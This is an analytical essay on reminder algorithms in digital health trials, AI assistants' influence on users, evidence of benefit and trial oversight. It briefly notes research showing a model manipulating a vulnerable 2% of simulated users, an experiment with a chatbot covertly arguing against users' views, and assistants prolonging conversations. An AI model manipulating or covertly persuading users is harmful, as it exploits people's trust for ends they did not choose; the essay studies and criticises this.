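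| Every second slot, including the latest | 0.52 | 100 | 0 |
| Every slot except the latest two | 0.79 | 100 | 0 |
| Every slot except the latest | 0.89 | 200 | 100 |
| Every slot | 1 | 200 | 100 |

For a good brusher, the penalty thus in effect limits the app to about one prompt a day. Someone who gets a prompt every morning has a dose of 0.52 by the evening, so an evening prompt would incur a penalty of 100. By the next morning, the dose has fallen to 0.48 and a prompt again carries no penalty. The app could send a prompt every morning for all 70 days without penalty.

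A penalty of 100 nearly rules out prompts for these people. Someone who already averages over 111 seconds can gain at most about 69 on average, because the score stops at 180. The algorithm could only approximate the rule, however. Its estimate of a prompt's value adds up separate contributions from brushing, dose and other factors, so it cannot represent a sudden jump at a dose of 0.5 that affects only good brushers. Instead, it would learn that prompts gradually lose value as brushing and dose increase.

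The evidence for the thresholds is weak. The earlier brushing studies had sent no messages, so they could not show how people react to too many. Trella and colleagues therefore simulated users who responded less to prompts when they received too many and recovered if the app sent fewer for a week. In every version of the simulation, the algorithm with no penalty did worst. But the simulated users became less responsive at exactly the thresholds written into the penalty. The result shows that a penalty helps if real people habituate at those thresholds, but the simulation could not test whether they do.

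### Attention and future responsiveness

The main objection to this penalty is that it treats a person's attention only as a means to later brushing. The 2022 paper explicitly assumes that, in the simulation, the only bad consequence of sending a message is that the person responds less to later ones. The team compared penalties by the total brushing quality they produced. When habituation was mild in the simulation, the best average result came with no extra penalty for prompting good brushers. Because the simulation counted only brushing, interrupting these people more often did not count as a harm as long as they kept responding.

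Limiting reminders only to keep users responsive does not protect Rosa, who brushes after every reminder, because it gives the designer no reason to send her fewer. The problem is plainer on the last evening of the trial. The final prompt has no later prompts that it could make less effective, so by the same reasoning the app should send it to anyone it would help at all, however tired of prompts they are.

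The actual penalty is better for Rosa than one that strictly followed the reasoning behind it. It depends on how many prompts she has received, not on whether she still responds, and it applies on the last evening as on any other. A defender could add that annoyed users usually respond less, since people tend to stop using an app that irritates them, and that brushing is much easier to measure than irritation. This defense is fair for a 70-day trial with at most two prompts a day, but it is weaker for people who cannot easily ignore the messages, such as employees using an app their employer provides, or people like Rosa who feel guilty when they ignore them.

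Designers who wanted to protect users' attention for its own sake would have to assign it a value that doesn't depend on later behavior. The weighted reward of Mandyam and colleagues, described earlier, does this by letting users say how much quiet matters to them. Occasionally asking users whether the prompts annoy them would also help, though each question is another interruption. A hard cap on prompts requires no measurement, so it is probably the better protection for people who would never complain.

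### Prompts sent for the sake of the data

Research adds some burden that no penalty can remove. Oralytics, like MiWaves, kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so over 140 slots a participant could expect between 28 and 112 prompts, whatever the algorithm learned about them. The team's 2022 simulations used limits of 0.1 and 0.9, which would have given a range of 14 to 126.

Such limits stabilize the weights described earlier, which researchers use in later analysis. A prompt that the algorithm had a 1% chance of sending counts a hundred times, while one with a 20% chance counts five times. Liao and colleagues kept their probabilities away from 0 and 1 for the same reason.

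The lower limit burdens participants most when the algorithm has learned that prompts do not help them. After the trial, Trella and colleagues examined what the algorithm had learned about 16 combinations of circumstances. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no effect in those circumstances, and checked whether the real algorithm's estimates differed from what chance would produce. One clear result was that a morning prompt was ineffective for people who already brushed almost ideally, had received prompts 45% of the time over the past week and had opened the app the day before. The algorithm learned from a reward that included the penalty, so this finding may partly reflect the designers' assumption about good brushers. Under the lower limit, these people still had at least a one-in-five chance of a prompt every morning.

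People received a moderate number of prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues analyzed 69 participants and found that they received an average of 48 prompts each, in about a third of all slots. A limit on the number of prompts does not address those that arrived after brushing, because badly timed and useful prompts count equally toward the limit.

In the Oralytics team's current trial, the app now adapts the timing of its prompts but decides whether to send each one with a fixed probability of 0.5. It no longer sends fewer prompts when someone has had a lot or is already brushing well. Participants in the treatment group get about one prompt a day for up to 135 days, compared with about 0.7 a day for 70 days before. Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of the half-days when they brushed, compared with 49% if the app had used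 the times they gave at the start.

The value of the data can justify sending some unhelpful prompts during a trial. Once a company has finished testing a reminder, it no longer has this reason to keep sending it to people who don't benefit.

### Limits on the strength of influence

A dose limit works well for Oralytics because all of its prompts are short, prewritten and about equally forceful. Such a limit would restrict little of a general AI assistant's influence. Most of what an assistant says is in reply to questions, so it interrupts nobody, and one long conversation about whether to leave a job may change a person more than a year of brushing reminders.

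Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how far an AI system may change what a person wants. They call this "bounded influence." It compares two versions of the person's future, one with the system and one with some baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. At each time t, the influence is the distance between the preferences one would expect in the two versions:

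Δ(t) = distance(expected preferences with the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

The system must then stay within two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here δ is the cap at each step, B is a budget for the whole period, and T is the last step. Suppose a number from 0 to 100 represents how much someone values an early night. Without the assistant it would stay at 40, and with the assistant it rises to 46 on the first day and stays there, so the distance is 6 every day. A cap of 10 allows this, but a budget of 150 runs out after 25 days.

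A limit on the amount of change has the advantage of not relying on the person's approval afterward, which the influence itself may have produced. The patient Thomas, for example, was content with whichever decision his doctor's wording led to. Kanwal and Tran separately require that people still endorse the result when they look back, and the limit covers some cases where that test is too easy to pass.

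Kanwal and Tran intend the cap at each step to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. Under a cap of 10, the person's score could jump from a baseline of 40 to 50 overnight and fall to 30 the next day, a swing of 20 points, without breaking the rule. Limiting speed would require comparing each day with the day before. The budget, meanwhile, counts a lasting change again every day that it lasts. A program that permanently persuaded someone to care about their teeth would eventually exhaust any budget, while a fad that faded in a week would use up little. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss a system that is equally likely to push a person strongly in either direction.

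The choice of baseline causes more trouble than any of these. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For the person whose score rose to 46, a baseline with no assistant gives an influence of 6. If the baseline is a friend whose frequent remarks about sleep would have raised the score to 45, the influence is 1. If the company uses its own existing product as the baseline, that product's influence is zero by definition.

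Measuring change against a baseline of no intervention also fails to separate wanted from unwanted change. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking hopes to end up far from where they would otherwise be. Kanwal and Tran accept that this baseline is inadequate when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. It might be reasonable to let users set the budget for goals they have chosen and keep it very small for everything else. An assistant could then help someone give up cigarettes over several months without also changing their views on marriage.

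Measurement is another obstacle, because nobody can directly observe a person's preferences or the life they would have led without the assistant. A micro-randomized trial can measure how one message affects behavior over a few hours, but not how a year's conversations affect what someone values. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the two limits or the baseline. For now, the proposal is more useful for making a company state what it is comparing its product with than as an enforceable limit.

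### Proactive messages and break reminders

Some commercial assistants now contact people first. *Business Insider* reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customizable chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations without being asked. A chatbot could do this only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot was to stop.

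These are hard limits, and the last is a good one because it treats silence as a reason to leave someone alone, whereas HeartSteps II staff responded to silence with reminders and phone calls. The rule about five messages is less convincing. Five messages show that a person has used the chatbot, but not that they want to hear from it again.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 for Pro subscribers. It does research overnight, based partly on the user's past chats, and presents a set of updates once a day. This schedule keeps the burden on the user predictable and fairly small, but it does not restrict what the updates are about, and a daily item about a user's weight could have far more influence than one about football.

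Break reminders are supposed to reduce use. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions, which users can dismiss. The company did this voluntarily, although some laws now require reminders in certain chatbots. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural and helpful. If it judges them by how little users dislike them, it may end up with a version that nobody acts on.

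Break reminders have the same problems as other prompts. People who see one in every long session will probably respond to it less over time, as HeartSteps participants did with suggestions over six weeks. A reminder may also interrupt someone who is close to finishing urgent work, or who is describing a crisis and could feel dismissed. Letting users choose how long a session runs before a reminder appears would avoid some of these problems, and would also mean they had asked for the reminder.

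A break reminder also doesn't limit what the assistant itself does. The user has to resist a long conversation that the assistant is still free to prolong. If an assistant suggests a break after an hour and then answers the user's goodbye with "one more thing," the company should change that reply before it works on the wording of the reminder.

Companies also need to count all of their messages together. A company could set separate limits for daily updates, follow-ups and break reminders, keep to all three, and still interrupt the same person six times in a day. The later version of HeartSteps avoids this by including its messages about prolonged sitting in the dose, a running total of messages, even though the algorithm that uses the dose does not decide when to send those messages. An assistant's maker could keep a similar total for each user, and let the user see it and set the maximum.

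## Evidence that the influence changes behavior and helps the user

Capping the number of messages limits the burden an assistant places on its users, but they may still get no benefit. Even a weekly break reminder is a needless interruption if it has no effect. Research ethics requires a benefit large enough to justify the burden and the risk. Before a trial, nobody knows whether that benefit exists, so a review board accepts a reasonable expectation of it and also counts the value of what researchers will learn. After the trial, an expectation is no longer enough, and anyone who keeps sending the messages should be able to point to a benefit compared with what would have happened without them.

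### Why the comparison matters

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) tested daily walking nudges on Fitbit users in the United States. In the first month, people whose nudges came from a learning algorithm averaged 6,282 steps a day, about 230 more than the 6,050 averaged by a control group that received no nudges. The average for everyone in the study had been about 5,620 the month before, so people walked more even without nudges. The study recruited inactive people between February and June, and some of them probably walked more because an unusually inactive month had ended or the weather had improved.

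Asking users whether they liked the nudges would not have shown whether the nudges helped them. In the exit survey, 77.6% of respondents in the algorithm's group said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family starting to exercise, but so did 48.9% of respondents in the control group, who had never seen a nudge.

Zhao sets out six successive steps for gathering evidence about a learning system in health care. Designers justify the goal and the reward, check whether existing data can answer their question, estimate how well the system would do, look for conditions under which it fails, test it on people, and keep monitoring it after launch. Zhao mainly warns that a good score on past data is not evidence that the system will improve anyone's care. Tests on people also differ in what they can establish.

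| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt or no prompt, at random moments | The immediate effect of a prompt, and whether it fades | Whether people are better off overall |
| Messages chosen by an algorithm or at random | Whether learning adds anything | Whether either is better than silence |
| Messages or no messages | Whether the program changes behavior | Which part of it does so |
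| Behavior after the messages stop, with and without the program | Whether a habit remains | Whether the habit improves health |
| Long-term health, with and without the program | Whether the program achieves its purpose | Why it does or does not |

### Four walking programs

Walking is the easiest behavior to study this way, because phones and wristbands count steps automatically.

| Program | People analyzed | Length | Main result |
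|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V1 | 37 | 6 weeks | 35 more steps in the half hour after a suggestion |
| DIAMANTE | 168 | 24 weeks | Daily steps rose by 606 with adaptive messages, 59 with random ones and 136 in the control group |
| PEARL | 7,711 | 60 days | With the algorithm, 296 more steps a day than the control group in month one and 210 in month two |
| NudgeRank | 169,667 | 12 weeks | With nudges, 180 more steps a day in a small group and 73 in a large one |

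*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that suggestions in the first HeartSteps trial added 35 steps to the average half hour, a 14% gain that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.06). Suggestions to take a walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the average, but the effect shrank over the following weeks.

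These figures cover only half-hour periods. Someone who walks at noon because the app suggested it may skip the walk they would have taken at six, and the noon walk would still count as a success. Qian detected no average effect of a suggestion on daily steps in the final week, although the trial was too small to rule one out.

The DIAMANTE trial tested whether texts chosen by a learning algorithm work better than texts chosen at random. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) reports that the trial recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression from public clinics in San Francisco and through online advertisements. The control group got only a weekly text asking about their mood. A second group also got daily texts of two kinds, feedback on their steps and motivation to walk, which a computer picked at random. For the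 third group, a learning algorithm picked the type of message and the time of day.

The adaptive group's daily steps rose by 19% over the 24 weeks, compared with 1.6% for random messages and 3.9% for the control group. This is the most impressive of the four results, but it doesn't isolate the value of learning, because the adaptive group also got about 18% more messages than the random group, which may explain part of its gain. Both daily programs could send nothing, but the algorithm skipped the feedback message 6% of the time and the motivational one 9% of the time, compared with 20% and 24% for the random program.

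The adaptive group also started lower. By the statistical model's estimates, it rose from 3,197 steps a day to about 3,803, while the random group rose from 3,698 to about 3,757. The two groups finished within 50 steps of each other. The gap at the start could have been due to chance, which makes the adaptive group's larger gain harder to interpret, because a group that starts low by chance tends to catch up without help. The trial also recruited only 195 of its planned 276 participants, partly because of the pandemic.

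PEARL avoids the first problem because everyone who got nudges got one a day from the same library. For one group, the nudges were chosen at random. For another, a fixed rule favored messages about the obstacles each person had named in an entrance survey. For the last group, an algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day. In the first month, the algorithm's group walked 218 more steps a day than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group, and both differences were statistically significant. The fixed rule did no better than random selection. User comments suggest this was partly because some messages wrongly assumed that people had sidewalks or stairs nearby.

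By the second month, the algorithm group's advantage had fallen to 147 steps over the random group and 135 over the fixed group. Both comparisons were among the four that the researchers had chosen as their main test, and none of the four showed a statistically significant benefit. The 210-step advantage over the control group was significant on its own, but that comparison was not one of the four.

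A more basic weakness is that Lee and colleagues analyzed only 57% of the 13,463 people they enrolled. They excluded people who were too active at the start or recorded too few days of steps. This left 59% of the algorithm's group but only 55% of the control group, so the comparison is somewhat biased if the people excluded from each group differed. Google, which owns Fitbit, employed most of the researchers. It deserves credit for reporting plainly that the main test failed, since a company with a product to promote might prefer to omit that.

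### Small gains across a large population

NudgeRank is a recommendation system that sends health nudges to more than a million users of a Singapore government app. Unlike the other programs, it was already close to an ordinary public service when its developer, CueZen, tested it. Three CueZen employees, Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (2024), report in *NudgeRank* that nudged users took 6.17% more steps than users who got no nudges.

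The paper's appendix shows that the headline figure of 6.17% comes from the 14,901 people, about one participant in eleven, who had joined only the government's exercise program. Among the 154,766 who had also joined its nutrition program, the difference was 1.89%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average gain of roughly 82 steps a day, or about 2.2%. A public health agency might still find that worthwhile, since the messages cost little and reach many people.

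The nudged users walked less during the test than before it, but so did the others. In the smaller group, the nudged users' average fell from 3,153 steps a day to 3,088, while the others' fell from 3,138 to 2,909. The nudges apparently slowed the decline, a real benefit that the researchers could detect only because they had a group without nudges.

Chiam and colleagues also report that people who opened more nudges walked more, from an average of 2,491 steps a day among those who opened none to 4,445 among those who opened three or more. The paper calls this a dose-response relationship, which implies that opening nudges caused the extra walking. It is much more likely that active people take more interest in messages about activity. The gap of nearly 2,000 steps is more than ten times the difference that sending nudges made in either group.

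### How long the effects last

All four studies measured people while the messages were still arriving. The effect of a HeartSteps suggestion faded within six weeks, and PEARL's advantage over its control group fell by about a third between the first month and the second. The difference in NudgeRank's smaller group persisted through all 12 weeks. In DIAMANTE the gains seem to have lasted 24 weeks, but the analysis fitted a straight line to each group's steps, so it can't show whether the improvement came early and then leveled off.

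None of these results shows that anyone formed a habit. A person who walks because a daily text prompts them may stop walking when the texts stop. To find out, researchers would have to turn the messages off and keep counting steps, ideally for months. A company has little commercial reason to run this test, since it might find either that its users no longer need the product or that the product never changed their habits.

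Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, acknowledge that programs can raise activity for a while without helping people sustain it. Their planned trial, ADAPT, will use a learning algorithm with 75 people for 36 weeks. The algorithm's reward will be a weekly measure of how people feel about being active, on the theory that people who enjoy exercise are more likely to continue. The design also accounts for the possibility that suggestions become a burden and make people value the app less, which might reduce their enjoyment of activity weeks later. The weekly measure is a better target than steps in the next half hour, but it also relies on an untested assumption that people who come to enjoy exercise more will still be doing it years from now.

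Even a lasting change in behavior may not produce the result people wanted. In one American trial, researchers sent oral health texts to parents of underserved children, while a comparison group got texts about general wellness. Over two years, the odds that a child met toothbrushing guidelines were 77% higher in the oral health group, but 43.0% of children in that group developed new tooth decay, compared with 42.7% in the comparison group. A company that measured only brushing would have considered the texts a success. Two years may have been too short to see a difference in decay, and better brushing may have other benefits.

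### What Oralytics and MiWaves have shown so far

Neither the Oralytics team nor the MiWaves team appears to have published results on whether its app changed the behavior it targeted. Trella and colleagues examined how the Oralytics algorithm behaved and left the main analysis of brushing for later. For MiWaves, a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah lists two primary outcomes, the percentage of participants who downloaded the app and the percentage who rated it positively. The registry posted results in June 2025. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants generally liked the timing and frequency of the messages. These are sensible outcomes to measure in a 30-day pilot, but approval is weak evidence that messages changed behavior, since people in PEARL's control group approved of messages they never received.

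The Oralytics counts that Gullapalli and colleagues published don't show whether prompts changed brushing. People brushed in 54% of the half-days when the app sent a prompt and, by subtraction, in 57% of the half-days when it did not. The algorithm was more likely to prompt people who had been brushing badly, and those people were less likely to brush anyway, so the lower figure is not evidence that prompts discouraged brushing. Researchers can correct for this because they recorded the probability of a prompt at every decision point. Without those probabilities, an analyst would have to guess. The counts also don't measure how well people brushed, which the trial set out to improve.

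The follow-up trial has a proper comparison group. It is enrolling 230 people and will run from January 2026 to September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, which reproduces the registry entry. Everyone gets an electric toothbrush. According to Veeva, both groups also get ordinary instruction and feedback for 19 weeks, and only one gets the coaching. The trial should show whether the coaching improves brushing. It will provide little evidence about the value of learning whom to prompt, because the new version of the app no longer does this.

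### Personalization that arises by chance

Even when a program works, its makers may be wrong about why. For example, they may take a steady trend in a learning algorithm's estimates as evidence that it has learned what a person needs. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether such a trend could have arisen by chance.

Misleading patterns are likely to arise by chance because the algorithm's decisions are partly random and each estimate builds on all the earlier data. Suppose someone happens to take several long walks just after the first few suggestions. The algorithm's estimate of how much suggestions help this person rises, and those early walks keep it higher for weeks. A graph of the estimates then stays above zero and looks like steady confirmation, although the evidence may come mostly from one good week.

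Ghosh and colleagues studied a later HeartSteps trial with 91 participants, 63 of whom had enough usable data. For each person, they calculated how often the algorithm had predicted that a suggestion would help. They counted the suggestions as apparently personalized if the algorithm had predicted a benefit at least 90% of the time or at most 10% of the time, which was true for 18 people.

The researchers then used each person's data to build a simulated version of that person, keeping the context and the unexplained variation in step counts but setting the effect of suggestions to zero. They ran the algorithm on these simulated people in 500 trials, where any apparent personalization had to be chance. In about 20% of these trials, the algorithm still appeared to personalize suggestions for at least 18 people, so the 18 seen in the real trial could plausibly be chance too.

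A closer look was more encouraging, because the algorithm had probably learned correctly that suggestions helped many people almost all the time. In the real trial, it consistently favored suggestions for 17 of the 18 people and consistently disfavored them for one. In every simulated trial, it consistently favored them for fewer than 17 people and consistently disfavored them for more than one. When the researchers tested the 18 people individually, 13 had patterns that rarely arose by chance.

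The test can also show which information an algorithm uses well. The team had expected people's engagement with the app to affect how they responded to suggestions, but four of 43 people seemed to show such a pattern, fewer than in the simulations. Variation in a person's recent step counts at that time of day mattered much more, with 39 of 60 people showing a pattern. In Oralytics, Trella and colleagues used the same method and found good evidence that an evening prompt helped people who had brushed badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped poor brushers who had received more of them, but that pattern was probably due to chance.

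Ghosh and colleagues describe their aim as "truth-in-advertising," which also applies to commercial products. Before a company tells users that its assistant has learned what works for them, it should check whether an assistant that had learned nothing would look the same. Passing this test would show that the algorithm had detected a real difference in whatever it was rewarded for, but it would not prove that the user was better off.

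### Who benefits when everyone's data are pooled

Pooling participants' data helps an algorithm learn quickly, but it can serve some people at the expense of others. Suppose a prompt makes 80% of participants brush for ten seconds longer and irritates the other 20% so much that they brush for ten seconds less. The average effect is a gain of six seconds. An algorithm that learns only the average will prompt everyone, and its results will look good. An algorithm can avoid prompting the 20% only if its data include something that distinguishes the two groups, such as the time of day or recent brushing.

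Trella and colleagues tested whether pooling data across participants had been worthwhile in Oralytics by rerunning the trial in simulation, based on 72 participants. Simulated participants averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing when the algorithm pooled data and 69.4 seconds when it learned about each person separately. The 25th percentile was 43.0 seconds in both versions. The researchers concluded that pooling had been worthwhile, but given how small the difference was, learning about each person separately would probably have worked almost as well.

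Checking the 25th percentile protects people who brush poorly, but a shared policy may be a bad fit for other people. A conscientious brusher who hates prompts could be worse off and still be well above the bottom quarter. Finding such people requires estimating the effect of prompts on each person, and with 140 decision points per person, those estimates are very uncertain.

Differences between groups are easier to detect, and they can be large. In DIAMANTE, people from the public clinics increased their steps by about 31% with adaptive messages, while those who joined online gained 12%. Among the online participants, the adaptive group's improvement did not differ significantly from the other groups'. Aguilera notes that most clinic patients have public insurance and rarely get access to such programs, and that the team had designed the messages with similar people. The result is hopeful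 because health technology often gives the most benefit to people who need it least. It also means a company could not assume the same benefit for customers it recruits through advertisements.

The makeup of the pool also matters. Women made up 86% of the people analyzed in PEARL, so an algorithm trained to raise the average there learns mostly from women. Zhao warns that a group that gets less help has fewer chances to show that the help works, which then seems to justify giving that group less. Oralytics and MiWaves guard against this with a minimum chance of a prompt, so their algorithms can never entirely stop prompting anyone.

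The main argument for pooling data across users is that a short trial yields little data about each person. This argument is weaker for an assistant that someone has used every day for three years. Companies still train general assistants on feedback from huge numbers of people, and the experiments with simulated users described earlier showed that a model can behave well with nearly everyone while manipulating a vulnerable 2%, which an average benefit would not reveal.

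### What trials of general AI assistants have measured

Few of the large trials of general AI assistants have tested whether the assistant changed people's habits and whether the change helped them.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more reported greater loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people.

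This finding attracted a lot of attention, but the researchers did not randomize how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, and they socialized slightly less. Both changes might have happened without ChatGPT, just as PEARL's control group gained more than 400 steps a day without any nudges.

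In a later, larger set of trials with 3,532 users in all, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They found that a month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with an AI model for 20 minutes, either about a personal matter such as health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about something casual. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. People may exaggerate how well they follow advice, and well-being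 is an imprecise measure of whether someone made a good decision about a job. Still, if the reports are roughly right, a single conversation can change what many people do without making them noticeably better off.

The evidence is stronger for persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of influence than survey answers because they are actions. But people donated once, soon after the conversation, and the experiment measured how much they gave rather than whether they were later glad they had.

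*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their views by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

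This result is reassuring about one kind of hidden influence, and it weakens the excuse that persuasion has to be secret to work. But the two conditions differed in more than secrecy, because a conversation devoted to a policy contains far more argument about it than occasional remarks do. The result also concerns political opinions, which many people hold firmly and often hear others dispute. A nightly remark that makes someone slightly more likely to reopen the app the next day would meet less resistance.

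A company can't tell from evidence about persuasion whether its assistant helps people sleep or exercise, or whether it harms them, because people can change their opinions without changing their habits. When people joined PEARL, the entrance survey showed that belief in the benefits of exercise was already among their strongest points. They were weakest on planning and on having others to exercise with. An assistant could convince them of the value of walking without getting them to walk. Another could get them walking without arguing for it, by suggesting a time and a friend to call.

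A company could test fairly cheaply whether its AI's influence changes behavior and helps users. If thousands of users ask for help going to bed earlier, it could invite them to join a study in which half get check-ins now and half get them two months later. It could compare how both groups sleep and how they feel during the day, then stop the check-ins for the first group and see who still goes to bed on time.

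## Oversight of a learning algorithm during a trial

If a company ran that sleep study with a learning algorithm deciding who got a check-in each night, the algorithm would be deciding differently by the second month, and whoever approved the original plan would not know what participants were getting. The Oralytics and MiWaves teams responded to the same problem by fixing the learning procedure in advance, monitoring the software every day, and saving enough data to work out later why it had sent each prompt.

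### Approving a treatment that keeps changing

An institutional review board (IRB) that reviews a drug trial knows what participants will take, because the drug stays the same throughout and researchers have to ask the board before changing the dose. Oralytics updated its rule for sending prompts weekly, producing roughly 40 versions, and MiWaves updated its rule daily, so no board could have reviewed each version before participants encountered it.

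A board can instead review the limits that every version of the algorithm must stay within, such as which actions it may choose and with what probability. This is adequate if even the worst version those limits allow would be acceptable. At worst, Oralytics could send two prewritten messages a day, so the board took little risk in approving a procedure whose results it could not foresee. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that when an action could have side effects, as a drug does, the limits on the algorithm's choices must depend on the participant's current condition.

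Existing quality standards for medical AI are less helpful for an algorithm that learns during a trial. Trella and colleagues explain that many of these standards assume developers train a model on past data, test it and then leave it unchanged. Reviewers can ask how accurate such a model is, and researchers can report which version doctors used. When an algorithm learns during the trial, researchers can evaluate what it has learned only after the trial ends. Until then, they can mainly check whether it is running properly.

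### Registration and the "one-way door"

The US National Institutes of Health required Oralytics to be publicly registered, which serves a scientific purpose. Trella and colleagues explain that if a team changes the algorithm halfway through a trial, other researchers can't tell which treatment produced the result. The Oralytics team therefore wanted the algorithm to run without major improvised changes. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* calls decisions about the algorithm's design a "one-way door" because, after a registered trial starts, a team can't reverse them until it ends.

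The registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, only loosely specifies the algorithm. Its description of when prompts become more or less likely would fit many different algorithms, including one with no penalty for frequent prompts. The entry also omits the limits on the probability of a prompt, which the team tightened between its 2022 simulations and the trial. The team had good reasons to adjust its plans before starting, but an outsider would need a complete, dated specification to confirm that nothing changed afterward, which the registry lacks.

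Teams therefore do most of their testing before the trial. Ghosh and colleagues recommend building a simulation from earlier data and running candidate algorithms in it under different assumptions, such as how well prompts work and how much data goes missing. The Oralytics team also tried a pilot version on ten people in spring 2023, then started the main trial with the final version that fall. In a 2026 paper, Harvard engineer Asim Gazi argues more generally for settling design decisions between deployments rather than during them, but adds that deployments are too expensive for a team to test every decision this way.

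A team that sets its design in advance can still repair faults, and both teams changed software during their trials when it broke. It is harder to decide whether to make an improvement that would help current participants but also change the treatment under study. If staff had noticed in the fifth week that many prompts were arriving too late, sending them earlier would have spared participants some useless interruptions but made the results harder to interpret. It seems fair to leave a mistimed toothbrushing message until the next trial, but a team that found its messages were making people ill would have to act at once, whatever design it had registered.

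### Algorithm fidelity and its three levels of severity

Trella and colleagues introduce the term "algorithm fidelity" for the requirements that a learning algorithm in a trial safeguard participants and keep the data usable for scientific analysis. In practice, the people who build and run the algorithm are responsible for meeting these requirements, although Trella and colleagues describe this as the algorithm's responsibility.

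The algorithm could harm participants by sending so many prompts that they tire of them and drop out, or so few that they lose the intended benefit. It could also drain a phone's battery or fill its storage. The data could become unusable if the software failed to record details such as the probability of sending a prompt. Algorithm fidelity covers only problems that the algorithm causes or controls, so it excludes a crash of the app itself.

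Before the trial, the developers list everything they think could go wrong and assign each problem one of three levels.

| Level | What the problem affects | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the scientific value of the data | Fixes it immediately | Someone gets far too many prompts, or the database stops saving data |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or to personalize prompts | Fixes it soon, while a backup procedure runs | Toothbrush data fail to arrive |
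| Green | The accuracy of later analysis, if nobody records the problem | Writes down what happened, when, to whom and how the team fixed it | A restart of the system |

Teams should agree in advance on who records green problems, because several teams usually share the work. In Oralytics, different groups built the app, the learning algorithm and the central program that passed information between the two. If each group assumes that another is recording failures, an analyst may later mistake a week without prompts for a decision by the algorithm.

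### Checking for too many or too few prompts

Oralytics staff checked a dashboard every day to see how many prompts each participant had received. According to Trella and colleagues, the team had too little time before the trial to automate this check. MiWaves had an automated version that emailed staff and developers.

The two trials set different thresholds. Oralytics counted it as a red problem if the algorithm had assigned someone a prompt at all 14 decision points in the past week, or at none of them. MiWaves used a stricter limit of 80% in either direction, meaning a message at 12 or more decision points or no message at 12 or more. It also checked whether more than 80% of all active participants had received the same decision at once, and whether any probability had gone outside the range of 0.2 to 0.8.

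Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts. For MiWaves, this is slightly surprising, because a random process sometimes produces extreme weeks even when nothing is wrong. If the chance of a message is one half each time, the probability of at least 12 messages in 14 decision points is 106/16,384, and the probability of at least 12 without a message is the same, for a total of about 1.3% a week. With 122 participants over four weeks, that implies about six false alarms, and more if people's probabilities stayed well above or below one half. Perhaps staff looked into such alarms and dismissed them as chance, or perhaps the probabilities varied in a way that evened out the weekly totals. A team should work out beforehand how often an alarm will go off by chance, since staff who get many false alarms will start to ignore them.

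### What happens when the algorithm fails

A fallback method is a procedure the team chooses in advance to take over when the learning algorithm fails. It can turn a red problem into a yellow one, because participants still receive a reasonable treatment while the developers make repairs. Some red problems have no fallback. If the database fails to save a value, the team can't replace it, and if the team counts prompts weekly, it can't discover an excess until the week is over.

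Oralytics relied mainly on a backup schedule. Every morning, the system decided, for each decision point in the next 70 days, whether to send each participant a prompt, and made the schedule available to the participant's phone. If the system broke down, the app could continue with the last schedule it had received. Decisions further ahead were less personalized.

| Part of the schedule | How the system decided |
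|---|---|
| Today (2 decision points) | Current model and current information about the participant |
| The next 13 days (26 decision points) | Current model, with the latest brushing average and an assumption that the participant had not opened the app |
| The remaining 56 days (112 decision points) | A prompt with probability 0.5 |

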